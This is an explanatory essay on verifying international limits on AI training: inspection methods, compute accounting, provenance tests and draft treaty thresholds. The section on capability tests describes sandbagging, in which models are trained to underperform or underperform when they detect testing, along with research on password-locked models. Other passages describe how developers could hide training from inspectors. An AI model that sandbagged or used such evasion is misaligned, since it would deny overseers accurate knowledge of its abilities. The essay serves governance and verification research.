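An inspector with no access to a company's software can measure how much power the chips draw and how much data moves between them. In pretraining, all the chips compute, then all exchange results, over and over, day and night, so the whole cluster's power use has a regular rhythm. When the chips serve customers, the load varies over the day because customers send more requests at some hours than at others. Rollout generation is steadier, but so is a lot of ordinary inference, such as summarizing a million documents overnight.

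Memory use is more informative. Chips that only run a model hold its weights, at one or two bytes per parameter, and a cache of the text being processed. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips also hold gradients (how much and in which direction each weight should change) and running averages of past gradients. For a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters), that is around 26 terabytes, compared with 1.6 to 3.2 for the weights alone. But if a developer generates rollouts on one set of chips and updates the weights on another, the first set uses memory just as it would when serving customers.

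An inspector who could trust the code and logs could use them to tell RL from inference, because an RL run needs an optimizer, a set of problems and a program that scores the answers. But the code and logs also contain some of the company's most valuable secrets, and a company breaking the rules has a strong incentive to falsify what it hands over.

| | Pretraining | RL: generating rollouts | RL: updating the weights | Serving customers |
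|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power use | Constant, with a regular rhythm | Fairly steady | Like pretraining, on fewer chips | Varies with demand |
| Traffic between groups of chips | Very heavy | Text out, new weights in | Text in, new weights out | Text in and out |
| Memory per parameter | About 16 bytes | 1 to 2 bytes, plus cache | About 16 bytes | 1 to 2 bytes, plus cache |
| Code | Optimizer | Inference code | Optimizer and scores | Inference code |

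Only part of an RL run looks like training, and that part may take less than half of the chip hours. Generating answers, which looks like ordinary inference, accounted for about 20% of the arithmetic in R1-Zero's RL. But if the chips reach 5% of their rated speed while generating and 35% during the rest of the work, generation takes 64% of the chip hours.

### How much traffic RL needs

In ordinary pretraining, a developer divides the data among several copies of the model, which have to combine their weight updates after every step. For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters at two bytes each, every copy has to send and receive about 3.2 terabytes per step, or 160 gigabytes a second if a step takes 20 seconds. A copy that serves customers at 50,000 tokens a second sends out only about 200 kilobytes a second, at around four bytes per token.

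RL needs much less traffic than pretraining, and nearly all of it consists of new weights. If a developer trained a model of this size with R1-Zero's setting of 512 answers per step, and the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, each step would produce about 5 million tokens, or 20 megabytes. The chips that generated the answers would then need the updated weights, which take up at least 1.6 terabytes, 80,000 times as much as the answers. An inspector would therefore learn more from the data going into those chips than from the text coming out.

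RL can also work over slow connections. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect used RL to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Contributors around the world generated rollouts on their own machines and sent them over the internet to a central group of chips, which updated the weights and sent out new copies. At two bytes per parameter, a copy is 64 gigabytes and takes about 14 minutes to download at 600 megabits a second. The contributors could keep generating rollouts with slightly old weights until the new ones arrived.

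Ordinary pretraining over the same connections would have to exchange about as much data after every step. If a step took ten seconds of computation, the chips would spend almost 99% of their time waiting. Developers can reduce the waiting by compressing updates and exchanging them less often, as the developers of Covenant-72B did, but that model is far smaller than frontier models.

Most verification research has focused on large runs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how to check that a data centre is not doing a large pretraining run, and note that governments may later have to cover post-training or inference too. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cover the use of thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months use 2.9 million chip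 hours, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's pretraining and far more than the 101,000 used for R1-Zero's RL.

### Limiting the bandwidth between chips

Scher and Thiergart consider bandwidth limits especially promising. An inspector would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128. The chips in each group would keep their fast connections to one another but have only a slow connection to anything outside, fast enough for text but not for gradients. The inspector would need access to the building but would not have to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing technology would probably be enough.

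If each group could send and receive 10 megabytes a second, exchanging the gradients for a model of V4-Pro's size would take 44 hours per step, even at one byte per parameter. RL spread over several groups would also slow down, because every group needs the new weights. At 44 hours each, R1-Zero's 10,400 updates would take more than 50 years. A developer could send updates less often or make them smaller, so the real slowdown would be less severe, but it is hard to say by how much because researchers have had little reason to develop training methods for such slow connections.

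A bandwidth limit does not restrict work inside a group of chips. A group of 128 Nvidia H100s running at 20% of their rated speed performs about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP a day. Going by DeepSeek's settings, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took roughly 8 × 10²² FLOP, so one group could do that much arithmetic in about five weeks. The s1 fine-tuning run needed only 16 chips, so the limit would not have affected it.

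Memory wipes might stop these smaller runs. The inspector periodically clears each group's memory and lets the company reload only approved weights, so the group loses any changes it has not already sent elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that wipes every few minutes would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. Its author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a workaround, if one exists, unless AI greatly speeds up the research.

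Current methods are much slower than that. In an initial test, the engineering firm Amodo Design apparently took about 24 hours to wipe one rack in a way that an inspector could verify, and more than 100 terabytes of memory remained unwiped. The s1 fine-tuning took 26 minutes, so a company could run it about 55 times in 24 hours.

### Classifying the work

Inspectors could also infer the type of work from measurements such as power use. Researchers would collect measurements from jobs they know to be pretraining, RL or inference, and train a classifier to tell them apart. Inspectors would investigate any job that the classifier labels as training. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would be easy against a government with the resources to disguise its work. They think it would be more feasible if inspectors could see the code temporarily, because this would provide correctly labelled examples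 from the data centre itself.

RL is probably the hardest case, because the chips that generate rollouts are doing inference. When Cursor's coding model answers a customer, no measurement of the chip can show whether the company will later train on the result. A classifier is more likely to recognize the weight updates, particularly if they run on separate chips.

There appear to be no published error rates for classifiers of this kind when an operator is trying to hide RL. Even a good classifier could produce many false alarms. If it catches 95% of RL jobs and wrongly flags 1% of inference jobs, and one job in 1,000 is RL, only about one flag in 12 will be correct.

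Companies could instead label their own work and let an auditor check the labels. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log its chip hours by type of work, along with the user, the model and the data. For inference, the log would also record whether the output feeds into training, which a classifier cannot determine from the chips. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and a third party would verify it. RL rollouts would count as internal inference, along with tests and the company's own coding agents. The log would not include transcripts for customers whose data the company has agreed not to keep.

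Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the auditor's task into confirming that the chips the auditor can see are doing what the company says and ensuring there are no hidden uses of compute elsewhere.

Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their scheme would be too weak to verify a slowdown. They estimate that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat, though nobody has tested this. That would be accurate enough to confirm the cut in their example, where a company reduces its research on AI capabilities from 66% of its compute to 20%. But for a company with 100,000 chips, 6% of its compute is 53 million chip hours a year, enough to repeat R1-Zero's reinforcement learning about 520 times.

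This helps explain a disagreement about what inspectors can already verify. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute and its split between training and inference among the things inspectors can check now or in the near future. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that such totals are not enough when a country might gain a strategic advantage by cheating. Both can be right, because a total accurate to within a few percent can still miss a lot of RL.

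### Re-running a random sample

An inspector can check a company's account of its computing work by repeating some of that work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which network taps copy the data entering and leaving the chips. The company commits to its records at the time, for example by handing over a short code calculated from them, which will no longer match if anyone changes the records. The inspector later picks some records at random, and a computer with no outside connection runs the declared program on the recorded input and compares its output with the original.

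If a share f of the work is undeclared and the inspector picks n pieces at random, the chance of picking at least one undeclared piece is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

When a fraction f of the work is undeclared, an inspector needs about 3/f checks for a 95% chance of finding some of it. If 1% is undeclared, that means 300 checks, while 100 checks give a 63% chance. The table applies this to a data centre with 100,000 chips, which provides 876 million chip hours a year. Each check covers one chip hour, and the hidden work is the size of a run from an earlier section.

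| Hidden work | Chip hours | Share of the year's work | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3's pretraining | 2.664 million | 0.3% | About 1,000 |
| R1-Zero's RL | 101,000 | 0.012% | About 26,000 |
| s1's fine-tuning | 7 | 0.0000008% | About 375 million |

Checking for a training run like R1-Zero's would be practical, since repeating 26,000 chip hours of work takes only 0.003% of the data centre's capacity, but checking for one like s1's would take 43%. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that the inspector always recognizes undeclared work when a check covers it.

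Honest work can also fail the comparison because chips do not always add numbers in the same order, so rounding can differ slightly and occasionally change a token. Software that keeps the order constant prevents most of these mismatches. The AI companies DeepSeek and Thinking Machines already use such software in training, and Thinking Machines reports that it reduces speed by 5%.

Prime Intellect used a related check, called TOPLOC, for INTELLECT-2 because it had no reason to trust the strangers who generated its rollouts. Each contributor's machine recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. Prime Intellect then ran the answer through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and compared the fingerprints. In the company's tests, TOPLOC detected every altered model and raised no false alarms. A government with its own chips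 and engineers would be much harder to catch than a contributor trying to save money.

Where the rules allow a limited amount of RL, an inspector can re-run the declared RL to confirm that it took place as described. Re-running can also expose weight updates that a company has recorded as serving customers. But re-running a rollout from an unchanged model shows only that the model produced it, so the inspector needs other evidence of whether the company trained on it.

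The main obstacle is trust, because the inspector's computer needs the company's weights and code, and the text its customers sent, to repeat the work. Scher and Thiergart would use a data centre that both sides trust not to leak any of this, which they acknowledge would be very hard to arrange.

### Hardware that reports what it ran

Many AI chips can already check which software they start with or keep data encrypted while they work. With further development, such a chip could keep a signed record of the programs it runs, which an inspector could compare with what the company declared. Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But several technical problems remain unsolved, and a government might have to trust chips from a supplier in a rival country. Countries might also have to replace insecure chips they already own.

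A FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) could avoid that replacement. It is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the processor if someone tampers with it. It can save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. The snapshots make it one of the few methods that could catch fine-tuning, because they would contain gradients or altered weights even in a very small run. To be certain of catching s1's fine-tuning, it would have to take a snapshot at least every 26 minutes.

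In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David, in Somerville, 2026) still describes the technical tools for verification as not ready to deploy. David is not an expert, but Ansari also estimated two to three years for sealed hardware that certifies what it ran.

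Reporting a chip's location is closer to commercial use. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes an Nvidia anti-smuggling tool that can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. An inspector would still have to find out what the chip was doing.

Cryptography could replace some of the trusted hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that the model produced a given response. Such methods, called zero-knowledge proofs, can keep the model's weights secret from whoever checks the proof. Anthropic suggests that they could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

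Such proofs have traditionally required far more computation than the work they verify, but random sampling makes this less of a problem. Suppose proving a token takes a million times as much compute as generating it. A data centre that sets aside 0.1% of its compute could then prove one token in a billion. If it generates 10 trillion tokens a day, it could produce 10,000 proofs a day, which would almost certainly catch a company that used an unapproved model for 0.1% of its tokens.

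In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that regulators have to rely on companies' own figures for training compute because there is no technical method for verifying training. They argue that zero-knowledge methods could provide one.

### Inspectors and staff

Governments could start using some methods almost immediately. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors who can access digital records and question employees could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. Baker and colleagues also consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple, but think their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

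People can explain why a company generated a set of answers, which can't be determined from measurements of a chip, so methods that rely on people's accounts may be particularly useful for detecting RL. A large RL run also needs people to write the problems, build the scoring programs and deal with failures, and any of them could report it. But one person can fine-tune a model on a thousand examples without telling anyone.

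### Checking only for inference

Inference-only verification checks whether any training took place, so inspectors don't have to count training compute. Lui (2026) defines it in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* as establishing that monitored compute only runs permitted models. Governments would agree on a list of these models and record a fingerprint of each model's weights. Inspectors would then pick outputs at random and confirm that a permitted model produced them, either by re-running the computation or by using cryptographic proofs.

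This is easier than counting FLOP because an inspector can judge each output separately. To count a model's training FLOP, the inspector has to find every run that contributed to it, perhaps over many months and in several data centres, decide which runs the law includes and add up their FLOP. For a model as close to a threshold as V4-Pro, even a 4% error could change the result.

Inference also requires much less data than training. A million tokens of input take up about 4 megabytes, while a training step on a model of V4-Pro's size depends on about 26 terabytes of weights, gradients and running averages, more than six million times as much. An inspector could require that any output be reproducible from a permitted model and a few megabytes of input. Inference can easily meet this condition, but ordinary training cannot.

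Ordinary RL would fail the check almost immediately. R1-Zero's weights changed after each of its 10,400 steps, so only the first batch of rollouts came from the original model. Later rollouts may look like ordinary answers, but rerunning them on the permitted model would not reproduce the calculations behind them.

The check is less effective when a developer generates all the data with a fixed model before training on any of it. In the earlier example of iterated distillation, generating the answers took 84% of the compute in each round, and all of that would count as permitted inference. Inspectors could detect only the training on the chosen answers, which took the other 16%, and would miss even that if the developer used chips they did not know about. During a pause, developers could also stockpile synthetic data to use once training resumed.

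Lui reports that *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, recommends starting with inference-only verification and adding verified training later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, and that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in sites it could audit. If China had a million chips, the other 1.5% would be 15,000 chips. These could supply the chip hours used for R1-Zero's RL in about seven hours. The plan would therefore restrict large training runs far more effectively than small ones.

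The main argument for starting with inference-only verification is that it would make a pause on training much less costly. David (in Somerville) thinks that, with today's tools, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verifying that data centres run only inference could let them reopen to serve customers.

Lui cautions against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into this approach, though she does not consider it useless. Nor does she recommend moving straight to verified training, which is arguably technically harder but would allow some training to continue within agreed limits.

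That flexibility could affect how long an agreement lasts. A strict inference-only rule would forbid even routine fine-tuning, so a company could not retrain a model to remove a dangerous flaw. Governments would probably face growing pressure to allow exceptions, and inspectors would then have to tell permitted fine-tuning from forbidden RL. Starting with inference-only verification, as *AI 2040* proposes, still makes sense because inspectors have a simpler question to answer. But if nobody works on verifying training in the meantime, governments will eventually have to refuse every exception or take companies' word for what they trained.

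## Checking a model's capabilities, origins and total compute

Monitoring the chips in a data centre can establish what they ran, but not how capable the resulting model is. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), for instance, presents a method for proving to an auditor that a cluster ran no undeclared work. It does not settle what work the rules should allow or whether the declared work complied. Baker and colleagues treat compliance as a separate goal. They add that even a verified result, such as a low score on a risk test, needs further analysis to show that the rule reduces the danger it targets.

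An inspector who wants evidence about the model itself can test it, trace the models and data it came from, or audit everything the company's chips did during its development.

### What a capability test has to specify

Scher and Thiergart write that testing a rival country's model is difficult because the tester needs the right model, both sides need to keep their secrets, and the tests have to be effective.

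Hardware can help testers confirm that they have the right model while protecting both sides' secrets. Some Nvidia chips offer trusted execution environments, sealed areas that can run only code both sides have approved, without exposing either side's data. The tester can check that the weights in the sealed area match those the developer trained or deployed. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could keep out a well-resourced government.

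Matching the weights works only if they stay the same. Cursor releases new versions of its coding model several times a day, and testing each one thoroughly would take a lot of compute. Suppose a tester gives a model of V4-Pro's size five attempts at each of 100 tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt. That is 25 billion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, not counting the extra compute for long contexts. One such test would take only 0.03% as much compute as the model's pretraining, but daily tests for a year would take about 9%. A regulator could instead require a new test after a certain amount of further training, but would then have to measure that training.

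Effectiveness is harder to check because a score depends on the tester's effort as well as on the model's weights. AISI's larger token budgets and the s1 fine-tuning run both revealed abilities that a quicker test would have missed. Goemans and colleagues propose matching the tester's effort to the resources of a plausible attacker.

For a small criminal group, this might mean public scaffolds, a modest token budget and a short fine-tuning run. A government could do far more, and may also have resources the tester lacks, such as classified data on software flaws or dangerous pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved a model as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pretraining compute would have. They suggest developers work with national security authorities on such tests, but expect the results to be hard to generalize.

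Under a treaty, the tester also has to consider what the developer might do to a model after it passes the test. The tester should fine-tune the model with at least as much compute as the largest training run that inspectors could miss. If inspectors would notice a run the size of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning (RL), at 101,000 chip hours, but not one a tenth as large, the tester should spend about 10,000 chip hours improving the model before scoring it. Otherwise, a model could pass the test and then exceed the limit after further training that nobody noticed.

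### Why a score is only a lower bound

If a model completes a task, it can do that task, provided the answer was not in its training data. A failure is much weaker evidence, partly because of chance. When a model fails all n attempts at a task, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%, and a hundred are compatible with a rate of up to 3%. An attacker who can make more attempts than the tester may therefore succeed where the tester failed. If the true rate is 0.1%, a tester who makes 100 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts and can check the results has a 63% chance of at least one success.

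A model can also score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A company might train it to underperform, or the model might detect that it is being tested and underperform. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says this is probably detectable when companies hide a model's AI research abilities. Auditors could fine-tune the model on AI research tasks to bring out what it can do. They could also use AI systems to search the company's research records for any training that taught the model to underperform.

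Experiments give some support to the fine-tuning check. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability without the password. AISI later ran an exercise in which one team trained some of five models to underperform and another team tried to identify them. The second team could not do so reliably, because a model that imitates a weaker one well gives the same answers. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too.

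An improvement after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that anyone cheated. This matters less for enforcing a capability limit, because the regulator can use the higher score. A larger uncertainty is whether retraining would work as well on other models, since researchers deliberately built the underperformance into these ones. A model that learned to underperform on its own might be harder to retrain, particularly if it were capable enough to recognize what the auditors were doing.

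### Why a test after training comes too late for a prohibition

By the time anyone can test a finished model, the developer already has its weights. The model could be used secretly or stolen, and inspectors would struggle to confirm that the developer had deleted every copy. Testing at intervals during RL only partly solves this problem, because scores can rise suddenly, as R1-Zero's did when DeepSeek allowed it longer answers.

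Evaluators who work inside the company could at least test unfinished models. Amodei (2026) includes embedded evaluators among the five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. He introduced the idea in an earlier essay, where he wanted them to have access similar to an employee's.

Testing after training can still delay the use of a model. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, and Anthropic has committed to waiting 14. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated these waits using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model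 already in use, which is only slightly weaker. A wait also does not stop a company from training a model above the limit.

### Tracing a model's origins

A capability test doesn't show how a developer made a model, and some rules depend on that. To apply the EU's one-third rule, a regulator has to know which model a company started from and how much compute went into training that model. For a rule that counts teacher models, the regulator also needs a list of them.

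A full record of a model's origins would begin with a fingerprint of the base model's weights, then list every later training run with its code, its data, and the models that wrote or graded that data. Each entry would start from the final weights of the previous one, so an inspector could re-run a randomly chosen stretch of training and check that it led to the recorded result.

The workload logs that Dean and Larsen propose would contain much of this information. For each research job, a company would record the code and datasets, any jobs and AI agents that the job started, and any agent that started it. An auditor could combine these entries with the inference records to trace a student back to a teacher in the same company. If the teacher belonged to another company, that company's log would show only that a customer bought text, and the company might not know how the customer used it.

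Such records are better evidence of what a developer did include than of whether it left anything out. A developer could take a thousand worked solutions from a secret teacher model and record them as the work of human tutors. Inspectors would therefore also want tests that do not rely on the developer's account.

For fine-tuned models, such tests work well if the inspector has the weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, start from the fact that the order of the units inside a neural network is arbitrary. Two models trained from separate random starting points have unrelated orders, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps the order of its base. The test measures how similar two models are, then shuffles the units of one of them many times and repeats the measurement. If the original pair is more alike than all T shuffled versions, the probability of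 this happening with unrelated models is at most

1 / (T + 1)

With 999 shuffles, that is one in a thousand. On 210 pairs of open-weight models, the researchers correctly identified every pair that shared an origin. A developer could try to defeat the test by shuffling its model's units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues have another test that first matches the units by their activity. It withstands this kind of tampering and some changes of architecture, but it doesn't give exact probabilities.

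An inspector who can only send prompts to a model has to compare its answers with those of other models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) check whether a model agrees with its suspected parent much more often than unrelated models do. They tested more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. Of the models that the test labelled as derived, 90 to 95% were, and it found 80 to 90% of all the derived models. These are good results for a method that needs no access to the weights, but V4-Pro has 400 times as many parameters as the largest model tested.

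Distillation is harder to prove than fine-tuning. A student model trained on a teacher model's text usually starts from a different base model, so its weights don't especially resemble the teacher's. DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen, for example, should test as a descendant of Qwen and not of R1. Its answers might resemble R1's, but that alone would not prove distillation, since models also learn from one another's answers on the web. The teacher's usage records would be better evidence, if the company that ran it had kept them and knew who its customers were.

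Origin tests could therefore help the EU apply its one-third rule to modified open-weight models, although the regulator would still need compute figures for the original model. They would help much less with enforcing a rule like the distillation clause that New York removed, which would mostly require records from both companies.

### Accounting for all of a company's compute

A regulator who limits a company's total research compute doesn't have to decide which FLOP belong to which model. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026) takes this approach. Each company would convert its logged hours on different chips into a common unit and have AI and human reviewers classify each job as capabilities research or other work.

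Dean and Larsen define capabilities research broadly, to include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The main examples are experiments with algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases.

The table shows their example of a company's compute before and after a slowdown. They don't state the 1% in the second row, but it follows from the other figures.

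| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, output not used for training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, output used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer inference counts towards capabilities if the company trains on the output, directly or after paraphrasing it. The capabilities total in the example therefore falls from 66% to 20%.

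These accounts cover RL and synthetic data without a FLOP count for each model. The company keeps one total of the chip hours used for rollouts, weight updates, reward models, teacher models and synthetic data, so it gains nothing by moving work between stages. Nobody has to divide a teacher model's compute among its students or decide when a constantly updated model is finished.

The total also includes failed experiments and research on better algorithms, which compute thresholds ignore. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason to count them. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's AI research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half. He uses a simple model of research,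 in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour stayed the same, cutting capabilities compute from 66% to 20% would slow progress to 58% of its original pace. The real slowdown would probably be larger, because the AI agents that do part of the labour also run on the restricted compute. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover by itself, and would use the time to set up a more durable agreement.

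elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider such caps about as good as rules that delay the use of new models for AI research, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows progress immediately while a delay has more effect in the long run.

#### Auditing the accounts

Every disclosure would include an estimate of its own error and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a company hid capabilities research worth 1% of its total compute in that category, which makes up 11% of the total after the slowdown, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions covered a hidden project. Sampling would work well against careless labelling, but a company could describe a project misleadingly, and the sample does not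 cover inference for customers.

Dean and Larsen want misreporting to have legal consequences. They suggest companies first put the figures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, and later in financial disclosures or another document that carries real liability. They hope chief executives would then check the figures themselves.

Even so, Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, and rely on additional measures to limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities could actually be using 26%. In Tadepalli's model, the company would then progress at 66% of its original pace instead of 58%, so most of the slowdown would remain.

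*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes requiring tamper-proof evidence about each job, because totals alone can miss covert development. Dean and Larsen's log records individual jobs, and their auditor would check the disclosure against it. Between governments, however, the auditor would need independent evidence from the hardware that the log was complete.

#### What the accounts still miss

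Dean and Larsen's main worries include research done on outside compute and capabilities research labelled as something else. In an example from the AI Futures Project, an outside firm could use an AI company's model as a customer to generate RL rollouts or synthetic data, grade the results and send them back. The AI company would record this as ordinary customer inference, although it was part of training. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, and that auditors with extensive access check that they comply.

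It also proposes an alternative to judging which research improves capabilities. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute, such as 25%, on safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. A company could still use this compute for capabilities research, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. However, safety researchers might avoid the company's best models and methods for fear of revealing them. The AI Futures Project would therefore start at about 5% and raise the requirement if the work proved useful.

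A cap on the share of compute also becomes looser as a company buys more chips. The cut from 66% to 20% reduces capabilities compute by a factor of 3.3. If the company's stock of chips doubled every year, capabilities compute would return to its original amount after about 21 months. Better algorithms would loosen the cap further, because the same chip hours would produce more capable models.

The accounts therefore need capability tests alongside them. Lifland considers such measurements highly desirable for every proposal to slow AI development, and necessary for some. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government test companies' internal models and adjust the required shares of compute based on the results. If capabilities rose faster than intended, the government could tighten the limits without first working out whether the cause was RL, distillation or a better algorithm. But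 the tests give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, so the government might tighten the limits too late.

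## Does a full halt avoid the gap or inherit it?

A halt to AI development leaves part of the gap open unless it also switches off the chips. If governments ban all training but let companies keep running existing models, nobody can legally add capability through RL, fine-tuning or distillation, but people can still get more out of those models with longer reasoning, repeated attempts and better scaffolds. If governments instead allow training below a low cap, RL, fine-tuning, distillation and inference-time gains all remain possible on a smaller scale. MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, combines a low cap with a ban on research. It leaves inference mostly unrestricted because the models of 2025 seemed too weak for their use to matter much, an assumption that is now doubtful.

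### Three kinds of halt

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat training, post-training and inference as separate activities that governments may need to restrict. They write that if someone has already trained a dangerous model, governments would need to focus on inference, and limits on training would be less relevant.

Governments could combine these restrictions in three main ways. Under a low cap, developers may train small models and make small changes to large ones. Under a training ban, nobody may change any model's weights, but companies can keep serving existing models. Under a shutdown, the chips in data centres stay off.

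| Route to more capability | Low cap | Training ban | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Open up to the cap | Closed in monitored data centres | Closed in monitored data centres |
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Open, since useful runs can be tiny | Illegal, but small runs are easy to hide | Possible only on chips outside the shutdown |
| Distillation and synthetic data | Open for small students | Models can write the data, but nobody may train on it | Possible only on chips outside the shutdown |
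| More inference compute | Open | Open | Possible only on chips outside the shutdown |

A low cap restricts RL the most, because a heavy RL run takes a lot of compute. It does very little to stop fine-tuning runs as small as s1's. A training ban would make such a run illegal, but an inspector would still have to detect 16 chips running for 26 minutes. Even a shutdown would miss any small clusters that inspectors had not found, and the weights of existing models would remain on disks all over the world.

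### What MIRI's draft prohibits

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning, RL and repeated self-play as well as pretraining. A developer therefore can't escape the limits altogether by switching from pretraining to RL. Low-precision operations count in full, so using faster 8-bit arithmetic doesn't reduce the total.

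| FLOP in the run | Pretraining a new model | Post-training, or any training of a model that predates the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Allowed without a report | Allowed without a report |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Allowed with approval | Allowed with approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Any further training of an older model counts as post-training, even if it is ordinary next-token prediction. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had public weights. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using those models, but hope to prevent large modifications to them.

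According to the notes, the 10²³ cap is meant for these older models, although the definition of post-training also covers new ones. A developer training a new model could easily move the boundary by doing RL early, because the definition of pretraining includes RL that happens before the model is adapted to any task or domain. The higher limit of 10²⁴ would then apply.

To get approval, a developer must hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP the run will use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing. The treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model during the run and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. The run may use only techniques on an approved list.

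That list could do more against distillation than the FLOP limits can. The draft's definition of frontier methods includes data generation, so the technical body could omit training on a strong model's outputs from the list, and inspectors would see the data. But the list does not apply below 10²² FLOP, and fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples takes only a twelfth of that.

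MIRI describes the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP as a gamble that this much compute, with the algorithms and data available before the treaty, is not enough to train a superintelligence. The 10²² FLOP threshold is a second gamble, because developers below it need no approval and could use methods from illegal research without anyone checking. MIRI chose low numbers partly because it expected the treaty to take one or two years to come into force, and methods to keep improving in the meantime.

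The improvement may already have used up much of that margin. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A year after MIRI published the draft, a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore match a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the draft came out. The upper figure is well above the EU's threshold.

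### Runs that do not add up

The draft's limits apply to each training run, and it has no clause requiring successive runs on the same model to be added together. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips could do 10²² FLOP in about 17 minutes. Read literally, the text would let a developer train a model for 16 minutes at a time, all day, without reporting anything.

Inspectors would probably not accept that the sessions are separate runs. They would be monitoring the data centre's total chip use and could argue that the sessions form a single computational process. But the American and Chinese governments might disagree about when two runs count as one, and the training could finish before they resolved it. Keeping a running compute total for each set of weights, and carrying it over to any model derived from them, would settle the question in advance.

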